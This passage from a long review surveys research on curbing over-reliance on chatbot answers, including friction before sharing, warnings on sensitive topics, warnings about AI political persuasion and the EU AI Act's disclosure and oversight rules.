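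Drosos and colleagues tested a compromise in which critiques appeared automatically beside every suggestion, but people could ignore them. Their review of earlier work found mixed evidence on whether a system should offer such prompts unasked, and they concluded that it depends heavily on the context. A tool for investors, for example, might show such prompts only before an important decision.

Software could also decide when to show the opposing case. The example detector described earlier flags wrong answers at eight times the rate of right ones. For a model that is wrong 10% of the time, showing the opposing case on every flagged answer would help slightly, with a net gain of about four correct judgements in 1,000. It would do more harm than good for a model that is wrong 3% of the time, because the detector would need a ratio of about 22 to one to break even.

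## Pauses before sharing

A wrong answer usually harms mainly the person who accepts it, but sharing it can mislead everyone who receives it. Recipients may also have less protection than the sender did, because pasting an answer into a message leaves out the chatbot's fixed warning and often the confidence labels and coloured marks.

People also share things for reasons other than accuracy, such as to entertain friends or show which group they belong to. They may pass on a claim they would reject if asked whether it was true. In that case a pause could help without supplying new information, because it would give them time to consider a question they can already answer. But someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's advice often can't tell whether it is true.

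Almost all the research on pauses before sharing concerns news headlines and social media posts rather than chatbot text. Social media companies have tended to make sharing as quick as possible. Garland, Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue in *The case against efficiency* (2026) that this speed helps advertising revenue and engagement but often reduces deliberation.

### Explaining why a headline is true or false

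The best-known experiment is in Fazio (2020), *Pausing to consider why a headline is true or false*. It involved 501 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They first rated how interested they were in reading the stories behind 12 political headlines. They then saw those headlines again with 12 new ones and rated how likely they would be to share each one, from 1 ("not at all likely") to 6 ("extremely likely"). Half of the headlines were true. Before each sharing rating, 241 participants had to explain how they knew the headline was true or false. The other 260 only gave ratings.

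| Average likelihood of sharing (1–6) | Rating only | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|
| True headlines | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| False headlines | 2.11 | 1.79 |
| False headlines, new | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| False headlines, seen earlier | 2.07 | 1.85 |

People who only gave ratings were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones. Explaining lowered willingness to share false headlines (p = .003) but did not affect willingness to share true ones. The proportion of people who said they would be likely to share at least one false headline fell from 57% to 39%. Most remedies for over-trust in chatbots have not had such a selective effect.

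The effect on false headlines was about twice as large when people had not seen the headline before. Fazio suggests that repetition makes a claim seem truer, so people who have seen it before find less to object to when they have to explain their thinking. People have normally read a chatbot's answer, and perhaps worked with it for a while, before they share it, so a question at the moment of sharing may come too late to have its full effect.

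The experiment doesn't show that a delay works on its own. Having to explain may have slowed people down, made them draw on what they already knew, or signalled that accuracy was expected of them. Fazio lists all three possibilities and calls for research to separate them, which would require a group that waited without having to explain.

The result also depends on what people said they would share. Fazio cites evidence that the headlines people say they would share in surveys also get more shares on Twitter. This suggests that the ratings are a fair guide to which headlines spread, but it doesn't suggest that a question that lowers the ratings would also reduce real sharing. Participants may have rated headlines more cautiously only because the researchers had just asked them about truth. The drop was also small, 0.32 points on a six-point scale, although the ratings started so low that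 they had little room to fall.

The false headlines came from disreputable websites, and Fazio warns that results may differ when false stories are harder to spot. Chatbot errors are often harder to spot. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people could barely tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones by reading them. Someone asked to explain how they know such an answer is true might repeat the model's reasons.

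A lighter measure is the accuracy prompt, which reminds people to think about accuracy but doesn't make them justify every post. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's experiments on these prompts, with 26,863 participants in total. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a comparison group. This is stronger evidence than a single experiment, but it concerns stated intentions to share news.

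### Facebook's warnings and Twitter's prompts

Platforms can measure what people actually share. In *Informative Integrity Frictions in Social Networks*, Garcia-Pueyo, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) describe a message that Facebook showed when people pressed "Share" on certain posts, such as news more than 90 days old or links about vaccines. Users had to choose "Continue" to share the post. Choosing "Go back" or clicking outside the message cancelled the share.

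The company tested the message on links that mentioned COVID-19. The message gave some basic information about the website behind the link and directed people to Facebook's COVID-19 information page, but did not call the link false. A comparison group could share the same links without seeing the message.

People cancelled 45.8% of the shares on which the message appeared, but this figure probably overstates the message's effect. They pressed "Go back" in only 4.5% of cases and clicked outside the message in the rest, which could mean they had changed their minds or were just closing a pop-up. Some people also abandon an ordinary share before finishing it, and the paper gives no cancellation rate for the comparison group.

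The effect on what people saw is more informative. In the group that got the message, views of health links fell by 1.5%, while views of health links that fact-checkers had confirmed as misinformation fell by 12.9%. Across all topics, views of links fell by 0.4% and views of confirmed misinformation fell by 5.3%. The message therefore reduced views of misinformation much more than views of other content, even though it appeared on both.

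Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common misinformation is. Suppose people share 1,000 chatbot answers about health, 30 of them wrong, and 20 people see each one. If a warning reduced views by the same percentages as Facebook's message did for health links, it would prevent about 77 views of wrong answers and 229 views of right ones. The warning would be worthwhile only if seeing a wrong answer harmed people more than about three times as much as seeing a right one helped them. That is plausible for advice on drug doses, but less so for sleep tips.

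Garcia-Pueyo and colleagues worked at Facebook, and their paper doesn't give the number of users in the test. They measured what people in each group saw, not what the audiences of those people's posts saw, though they expect the benefit to be larger for those audiences. They don't explain why a message about people's own sharing would change what appeared in their feeds.

The test does provide evidence on habituation, which the short experiments with chatbot disclaimers could not. Among people who saw the message at least ten times, the cancellation rate fell by 25 percentage points between the first viewing and the tenth, levelling off at around the fifth. A message that people see often can therefore keep some of its effect, but a test that shows it only once will greatly overstate its lasting effect.

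Twitter used a more selective trigger, an algorithm that flagged replies as offensive. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) reports a six-week trial in 2021 with 219,052 users who had written at least one flagged reply. When users in one group tried to send such a reply, Twitter asked whether they wanted to review it first. They could send it unchanged, edit it or delete it. In a check before the trial, human reviewers judged 95% of the replies the algorithm had flagged to be toxic.

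Users sent 69% of these replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, only 37 were less offensive than the original, and three were more offensive. Other edits replaced a few letters of a swear word with asterisks. The pause therefore led people to drop or soften about one in six of the replies it interrupted.

Users who got the prompts sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the comparison group. They were also 12.9% less likely to write a fifth offensive reply during the trial. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the prompts did not discourage people from taking part.

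Katsaros and colleagues used the same algorithm to choose which replies triggered the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards. Some of the reduction may therefore reflect people disguising swear words so that the algorithm missed them. But other people's responses to the interrupted replies also became slightly less offensive, which suggests that the improvement was at least partly real. All three researchers worked for Twitter at the time, and the company funded the study.

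As on Facebook, the effect wore off with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw the prompt and fewer each time after that. They also became less likely to edit.

The trial is a poor guide to how well people would catch factual errors. People who have just written an insult can see that it is one and only need a moment to cool down, but someone about to forward a chatbot's invented statistic may reread it calmly and still find nothing wrong.

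### A simulation of friction with and without learning

In *Friction Interventions to Curb the Spread of Misinformation on Social Media* (2023), Jahn, Rendsvig and colleagues used a computer simulation to ask whether friction improves what people share or only reduces how much they share. A version appeared in the journal *npj Complexity* in 2025.

The simulation has 1,000 artificial users, called agents, who follow one another. Each agent's feed shows the 15 most recent posts from the agents it follows. When an agent acts, it writes a new post half of the time and reshares one from its feed the other half. Every post has a quality score and an engagement score, each between 0 and 1. The two scores are independent, so an engaging post is no more likely to be good than a dull one.

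Agents normally choose what to reshare by engagement. The probability of choosing a post is its engagement score divided by the total for the feed. Friction stops a given fraction of reshares. An agent that has been stopped before may have learned to choose by quality instead.

Suppose a feed has only two posts, a sensational one with quality 0.2 and engagement 0.8, and a careful one with quality 0.6 and engagement 0.2. An agent that chooses in proportion to engagement reshares the sensational post with probability 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%. An agent that chooses in proportion to quality reshares it with probability 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25%.

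Friction without learning reduced the number of shares but did not raise average quality. When friction stopped a tenth of reshares and agents always applied what they had learned, average quality rose by more than a third, to 0.47. When agents applied it half the time, average quality reached 0.41. More friction did not help, because it also stopped agents that had learned to choose well.

The finding about friction without learning follows from the assumptions. New posts have an average quality of one third, and agents that choose by engagement ignore quality, so the posts they reshare also average about one third. The friction stops reshares at random, and removing a random tenth of the posts doesn't change their average quality. The simulation can't show whether real people stop at random.

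Fazio's participants became less willing to share false headlines in particular, and the effect applied to the headline they were viewing, whereas agents in the simulation improve only on later shares. The Facebook message also reduced misinformation more than other content, without any quiz or lesson, although the details it gave about the website may have helped people judge the link. Friction can evidently be selective when it prompts people to use knowledge they have or gives them something relevant to consider. The simulation predicts the effect of a pause that does neither, such as a bare countdown.

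The assumption that a lesson makes people choose what to share by quality is optimistic. Jahn and colleagues propose a short quiz on a platform's own rules, with questions such as how it defines misinformation. Someone could answer that question correctly and still not recognise a false claim. In November 2025, the University of Copenhagen's *Small digital frictions can slow the spread of misinformation* described a test in real-world settings as the researchers' next step.

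### Fact-checks by a language model

Two lines of research come closer to text from language models, though neither tests a pause. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a model fact-checked headlines that people might share. The researchers showed 40 political headlines, half of them true, to 2,159 people in the United States. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Depending on their group, they saw no fact-check, one written by people, one written by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's version.

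ChatGPT gave these verdicts:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the percentage of true headlines that people believed or would share minus the percentage of false ones. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing. When people had to see ChatGPT's fact-checks, discernment did not improve on either measure.

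This is surprising for a model that correctly rejected 18 of the 20 false headlines. The likely reason is that it confirmed so few true ones. Human fact-checks helped mainly by making people more willing to believe and share true headlines, and had little effect on false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks also raised willingness to share by 11.1 points for the three headlines it correctly labeled true, but they lowered belief by 12.8 points for the four true headlines it labeled false.

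"Unsure" verdicts from ChatGPT raised belief in the two false headlines that received them by 9.1 points and willingness to share them by 9.8 points. The replies often contained wording such as "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support. Readers had also seen ChatGPT reject most of the false headlines, so a headline it did not reject may have seemed more believable by comparison. That inference would have been reasonable, because 13 of the 15 headlines that got an "unsure" verdict were true. However, the finding is based on only two headlines, and belief in the 13 true ones did not rise significantly.

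In the medical experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues, by contrast, "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to agree with the AI. That AI expressed doubt about its own answer, while the one in the study by DeVerna and colleagues expressed doubt about someone else's claim. A tool that checks an answer just before a user shares it would also be assessing someone else's claim, so any doubt it expressed could make a false answer look more credible.

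When people could choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict on a headline, about half opened nearly every fact-check and the rest opened few. How often they opened one did not differ significantly between true and false headlines. Those who opened a fact-check were much more willing to share the headline, whatever the verdict, but this may be because people look more closely at headlines they already want to share.

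ChatGPT 3.5 often had no information about the events in the headlines. A current model that can search the web should confirm many more true stories, so its fact-checks might work more like human ones.

### Warnings about misinformation written by AI

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 people in the United States. Most participants read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, that argued for trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. The article named either ChatGPT or a person as its author. Participants then rated how much they agreed with statements about the economy and how much they trusted text from AI.

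The article influenced people's views about as much when it was credited to ChatGPT as when it was credited to a person. Telling recipients that a forwarded text came from a chatbot may therefore do little to protect them.

The researchers tested several remedies on people who knew that the article came from ChatGPT:

| Remedy | Trust in AI text | Influence of the article |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, after the article | No significant change | No significant change |
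| Explanation of why AI makes errors, before the article | Fell | No significant change |
| Correction of the article, after it | No significant change | Fell |
| Both the explanation and the correction | Fell | Fell to a level not clearly different from that of people who never read it |

The explanation made people more sceptical of AI in general without clearly protecting them from being misled by the article they read. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people did not know enough economics to find the flaws themselves. The correction helped because it identified the evidence as largely wrong and described the main criticisms of the theory.

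The contrast between the explanation and the correction is less certain than the table suggests. In the experiment that tested both, the explanation's effect on the article's influence fell just short of significance (p = .07) and did not differ significantly from the correction's. No group read an accurate article after the explanation, so the experiments can't show whether the explanation would also have made people doubt good information. Other research suggests this is a real risk. Spearing and colleagues cite studies in which people were less willing to share headlines labelled as AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true.

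A correction is also hard to deliver, because someone has to discover the error and then reach everyone who received the text. A pause before sharing would be more useful if it could stop the text from going out, but these experiments measured participants' reasoning, not whether they would share the article.

### How copy and paste defeats a delay

No published experiment appears to have made people wait before posting or sending a chatbot's answer. Such a delay would be hard to enforce, because the company that produces the answer usually doesn't control the place where people share it.

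Facebook displays posts and runs the button for resharing them, so it can show a message before someone reshares one. People more often share a chatbot's answer by copying and pasting it. The chatbot company can detect the copying but not whether the person will send the text to 200 colleagues or keep it in their notes, so a pause on every copy would interrupt a lot of harmless use. An email or messaging program could add a pause before every message, but it can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the text, so it would also interrupt people sending their own writing.

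Users could also avoid a pause on copying by taking a screenshot, retyping a short answer or switching to a chatbot that has no pause.

The nearest test concerns computer code. In *Do Not Copy/Paste*, Olatunji, Klein and Djire (2026) instructed language models to put invisible or look-alike characters into the code they wrote, so that people could read it normally but it would fail to run when pasted into a program. The share of correct solutions that the characters disabled varied widely. With invisible characters, it was 84.6% for GPT-5.2 on one set of programming problems and 0.6% on another.

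Eighteen people then did two programming tasks with GPT-5.2 as an assistant. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who got the altered code rated their direct copying at 3.83 on the first task, compared with 5.00 for the others, and their understanding of the code at 4.50, compared with 3.00. They also needed more attempts, averaging 3.35 submissions instead of 1.33.

With so few people, these differences are only suggestive. Participants may have made the extra edits and attempts to repair faults the researchers had introduced, rather than to check whether the code was right. Olatunji and colleagues say the next study should log every exchange with the model to find out whether people are thinking or just looking for a way round the obstacle. They acknowledge that anyone determined to copy the code can retype it, clean it with a simple program or ask the model for a normal version. They also warn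 that hidden characters can interfere with screen readers, and that using them without telling people would be deceptive.

Inserting invisible characters would not work for most of what people share. A stray character stops code from running, but an email with invisible characters in it looks normal to its reader.

A web page can block all copying and pasting within it. Researchers do this to keep outside chatbots out of their studies, as in *Who Thinks First?* (2026), where participants could not copy text between the study page and other windows. Even within a single page, the block is not reliable. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes a survey that blocked copying and pasting for 51 people. Some answers still looked machine-written, including a 72-word reply about having dinner with Ada Lovelace. The block may have reduced chatbot use, but some people gave poor answers instead.

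Chen and Gero ran into the same problem with a design that revealed a chatbot's reply for only 15 seconds at a time. After early testing, they had to disable copying because people could get around the time limit by moving the text into their own document. Some people then asked the chatbot for shorter replies that they could take in before the text disappeared. One person gave up on the reply and wrote the paragraph alone, and another called the design "a waste of time".

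A pause on copying would also miss much of a chatbot's influence, because someone who reads a false claim and repeats it in their own words would not trigger it. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment about contaminated water, few people pasted text from the chatbot into their essays. Yet in the groups with access to it, between 64% and 94% of people wrote passages that overlapped with its replies.

Delays are more practical where one organisation controls both the writing and the sending, as with an email program with a built-in assistant or a chatbot that a university runs for its students. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that such tools could ask for a short summary, a test or a confirmation before generated code leaves the chat. An email program could similarly ask Fazio's question, how the user knows that a claim is true, before it sends generated text.

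Some of the people who most need such a pause may refuse it. *Drag or Traction* (2026) studied designers who used AI to develop ideas. One participant pasted the AI's output word for word when nothing prevented it, and rejected every kind of friction the researchers tried. Another accepted the delays but did other work while the AI ran in the background.

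## Warnings and pauses only on sensitive topics

A warning or pause on every answer mostly interrupts people when nothing is wrong. Designers could instead reserve these measures for subjects where a wrong answer can do serious harm, such as health, law and politics. Someone asking how much paracetamol to give a child would then have to read a warning or wait, but someone asking for a pasta recipe would not.

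Limiting warnings and pauses to sensitive topics would interrupt people less often, so they might take longer to get used to the interruptions. They would also spend the extra effort where errors do the most harm. Even a warning that makes people warier of right and wrong answers alike can be worthwhile if following a wrong answer does far more harm than ignoring a right one, which may be true of drug doses but is rarely true of recipes.

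Ignoring a right answer on a sensitive topic can also do great harm. Someone with chest pain who dismisses correct advice to call an ambulance may die. In a study by Bean and colleagues, cited by Blanchard and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios with either a language model or their ordinary resources. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the comparison group. Getting people to benefit from right answers is already difficult in medicine, and a warning that only adds doubt could make it harder.

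### What triggers a warning

The simplest trigger is a topic classifier, software that estimates the probability that a question belongs to a category such as medicine. The interface shows a warning when that probability passes a threshold.

Topic is only a rough guide to the stakes. A question about the history of penicillin is medical but fairly harmless, while a wrong answer to "How should I cook these mushrooms I picked?" could lead to poisoning, even though the question seems to be about cookery. A model could instead estimate the harm that would follow if the user acted on a wrong answer. This is harder because the stakes often depend on facts that the question leaves out. For example, grapefruit is safe for most people but not for those who take certain drugs, and a user asking for breakfast ideas may not mention their medication.

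Neither the topic nor the stakes show whether an answer is wrong, so a designer might combine them with a reliability score. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions, 1,000 of them medical, and the model gets 3% wrong on every topic. A classifier recognises 90% of the medical questions and mistakes 5% of the others for medical ones. The example detector described earlier flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones as low-confidence. If the two make their mistakes independently, the results are:

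| What triggers the warning | Answers with a warning | Wrong medical answers with a warning (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Medical topic | 1,350 | 27 |
| Low confidence | 1,210 | 24 |
| Both together | 163 | 22 |
| Either one | 2,397 | 29 |

Requiring both conditions removes nearly nine-tenths of the warnings and still covers 22 of the 30 wrong medical answers. However, four in five of the remaining warnings are false alarms, because the topic does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Limiting warnings to sensitive topics also leaves about 259 of the 270 wrong answers on other subjects without a warning, which is acceptable only if those errors are less harmful.

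A false alarm wastes a little time and makes people more likely to ignore the next warning. Failing to warn on a sensitive question can do more damage, because a user who has come to expect warnings on medical questions may take a missing one as a sign that the answer is safe, when the classifier did not flag the question as medical.

### Warnings against political persuasion

A chatbot can mislead people about politics without making a factual mistake, because it may have instructions to change their minds. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings about this in two experiments with 3,208 Americans.

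Participants gave their views on a political topic, discussed it with a chatbot for at least three exchanges, and gave their views again. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's starting position, or in a random direction for people near the middle. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5.

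Before the conversation, some people read a general warning that language models make unintended mistakes but can also serve aims other than accuracy, and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate by presenting only one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same text plus a specific warning, which gave the question and whether the AI had instructions to make them agree or disagree.

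The table shows how much less people's views moved towards the chatbot's side than those of people who saw no warning, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Experiment and warning | Reduction in attitude change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, general warning | 1.81 points | 0.74 to 2.89 |
| 15 topics, general warning | 3.23 points | −0.04 to 6.51 |
| 15 topics, general and specific warning | 3.50 points | 0.06 to 6.93 |

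Telling people which way the chatbot would push made almost no difference beyond the general warning (p = .86). But each group in the second experiment had only about 400 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage of the specific warning.

Without a warning, views moved by an average of 8.42 points across the two experiments. Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings of either kind reduced the change by 48%, and that the general warning alone reduced it by 46%.

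The evidence that the warnings worked is stronger than the evidence that they halved the effect. When the researchers averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, they got 2.06 points, which is only about a quarter of 8.42. The comparison is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Still, the percentage method could exaggerate how well the warnings worked. The second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group, so the unwarned people on one topic could change their views a lot by chance. The warning would then look more effective on that topic, and the topic would also count for more in the average.

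The warnings may also have worked better than they appeared to. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has tried to persuade them. Some of the 8.42 points may therefore not be persuasion, and no warning could have prevented that part.

### Naming the machine or naming its purpose

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found that the content of a notice matters a great deal. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no notice. A second saw a card with an "AI generated" label, which they could not leave for 10 seconds, and then a banner throughout the chat. A third saw the same card, but it also disclosed the position the chatbot would argue for and the instructions it had received, including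 one to hide its aim.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the fuller disclosure. The researchers ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in all three groups knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. The 10-second wait didn't help either, although the experiment tested it only together with the label. A pause before a conversation may do little if people have nothing new to think about.

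Both papers report that people resist more when they learn that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them. Neither shows whether it helps to tell people which view the chatbot is promoting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test a general warning about motives, and their disclosure included much more than the direction of persuasion. It also showed people that the chatbot had instructions to hide its aim, which may have put them on guard.

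A general warning would be easier to use. A chatbot company could show it in every political conversation without knowing what a campaign had instructed its model to do, whereas a specific warning depends on the campaign telling the truth. But a general warning would also appear when a chatbot was giving a balanced answer, and neither experiment tested what happens then.

### Resisting persuasion and catching errors

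Every chatbot in these experiments had instructions to persuade. No group read a warning and then talked to a chatbot that gave balanced, accurate information, so the results can't show whether warned people would have discounted that information.

Orchinik and Rand asked participants how much they trusted generative AI overall. The warnings lowered this trust by only 0.83 points out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers see this as a sign that the warnings were at least partly targeted. But people can keep their general trust in AI and still dismiss a true statement from a chatbot they have just been warned about.

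Some results from the UK experiment suggest that people did resist indiscriminately. The fuller disclosure reduced the chatbot's estimated persuasive effect on all 60 policies, some favoured by the left and some by the right. People who saw this disclosure also rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that governments might want to use chatbots to inform people. A health ministry that openly disclosed its aim of encouraging vaccination could face the same resistance as a dishonest campaign.

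Resisting persuasion is different from catching errors. Suppose a chatbot arguing for denser housing correctly states that rents fell in a city that allowed more flats, but gives a false figure for how many flats the city built. A warned reader might keep their original opinion and still believe the false figure. Another might spot the false figure but reasonably change their mind anyway because rents fell. If researchers measured only attitude change, the first reader would look better protected than the second.

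People who saw the fuller disclosure reported looking for flaws and mentally arguing back more than those who saw only the label. This might help them find mistakes, but the researchers did not test that. Many political questions also have no right answer, so the definition of appropriate reliance used for questions of fact doesn't apply to the opinions people form on them.

### Whether people are already more careful on some topics

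A warning or pause triggered by topic is meant to make people check an answer because of its subject, even when nothing in it looks odd. None of the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed varied the kind of content, so they can't show whether people already do this without a warning. Studies that used medical questions, for example, used no other kind, so any extra caution could have come from the task or the participants rather than the subject.

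It is unclear whether warnings help most on sensitive topics. If people already check medical answers carefully, a warning there will add little, and it might do more good on subjects where they are less careful.

Newer experiments fill only a small part of this gap. The two on persuasion found broadly similar effects across many issues, but all the issues were political. Warren and colleagues found lower trust in a medical answer, but this finding rests on ratings of a single question, not on whether anyone checked or followed the answer.

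A better test would give the same people right and wrong answers on both medical and everyday subjects, with warnings on a random half of each. Researchers could then record who doubted, checked and followed each answer. They would also need a group that saw warnings only on medical answers, to see whether those people became less careful about everything else.

### Who decides what counts as sensitive

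AI companies are well placed to choose which topics trigger warnings and pauses, because they can study where their models fail and change the list within days. But they have a commercial interest in keeping interruptions rare, and they may put warnings where they fear lawsuits instead of where users most need them.

A regulator could apply the same list of sensitive topics to every company and answer to the public for it. But official categories can be very broad. For a rule on labelling published text, the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives examples of "matters of public interest" that include politics, public health, consumer safety and any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. A chatbot that paused on all of these would pause on most questions about the news. A government could also abuse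 the power, for instance by requiring warnings on answers about corruption but not on answers that repeat official claims.

Users know their own circumstances best. Someone who takes blood thinners could ask for warnings on every question about drugs, without the company having to guess who is ill. But people who trust a chatbot too much are the least likely to turn on a warning. One compromise would be a short list of sensitive topics that applies to everyone, which users could add to but not shorten.

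Political topics are the hardest to agree on, because a warning can seem to take sides. Orchinik and Rand's 15 topics included the minimum wage and which public bathrooms transgender people should be allowed to use. A company that put warnings on only one of these would seem to be making a political judgement. Warnings on every contested subject would avoid favouritism, but they could make one-sided evidence look balanced.

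People would disagree less about which topics need warnings and pauses if designers chose them by the harm a wrong answer can do instead of by how controversial they are. Doctors with opposing politics can agree on what happens if a child gets ten times the right dose of a medicine. Some political questions would also qualify, since someone given the wrong polling date can miss the vote. A question about whether the death penalty is just would not qualify, though a warning about persuasion might still be useful.

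### What the EU's AI Act requires

The two provisions of the EU's AI Act that bear most directly on over-trust in chatbots are Article 50, which concerns disclosure that something is AI, and Article 14, which concerns human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Neither requires a reliability indicator on each answer or a pause before users accept or share it.

The European Commission's *Article 50*, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also put machine-readable marks on generated text, images, audio and video. Organisations that use AI professionally must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility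 for it.

These duties also cover providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output there, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. These notices and marks identify AI output but don't indicate whether it is correct. The label in the UK persuasion experiment did the same, and it had no measurable effect on persuasion.

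Article 14 mentions automation bias by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output. The amended Act postpones this duty from August 2026 to two later dates:

- From **2 December 2027**, it applies to systems in listed fields. Cuatrecasas, a law firm, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples.
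- From **2 August 2028**, it applies to high-risk AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary chatbot does not become high-risk just because a user asks it a medical question.

Article 14 contains one compulsory check that is close to a forced pause. When a high-risk system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. This rule does not yet apply, and it does not cover chatbot answers.

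It is also unclear what making people "aware" of automation bias requires. A provider might argue that a paragraph in the manual is enough, even though general warnings have had mixed results in experiments. Technical standards could settle the details, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the duty will be hard to enforce and that the law, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address how design and context cause the bias. For example, a hospital or benefits office that gives staff two minutes per case may cause more over-reliance than anything the provider displays on the screen.
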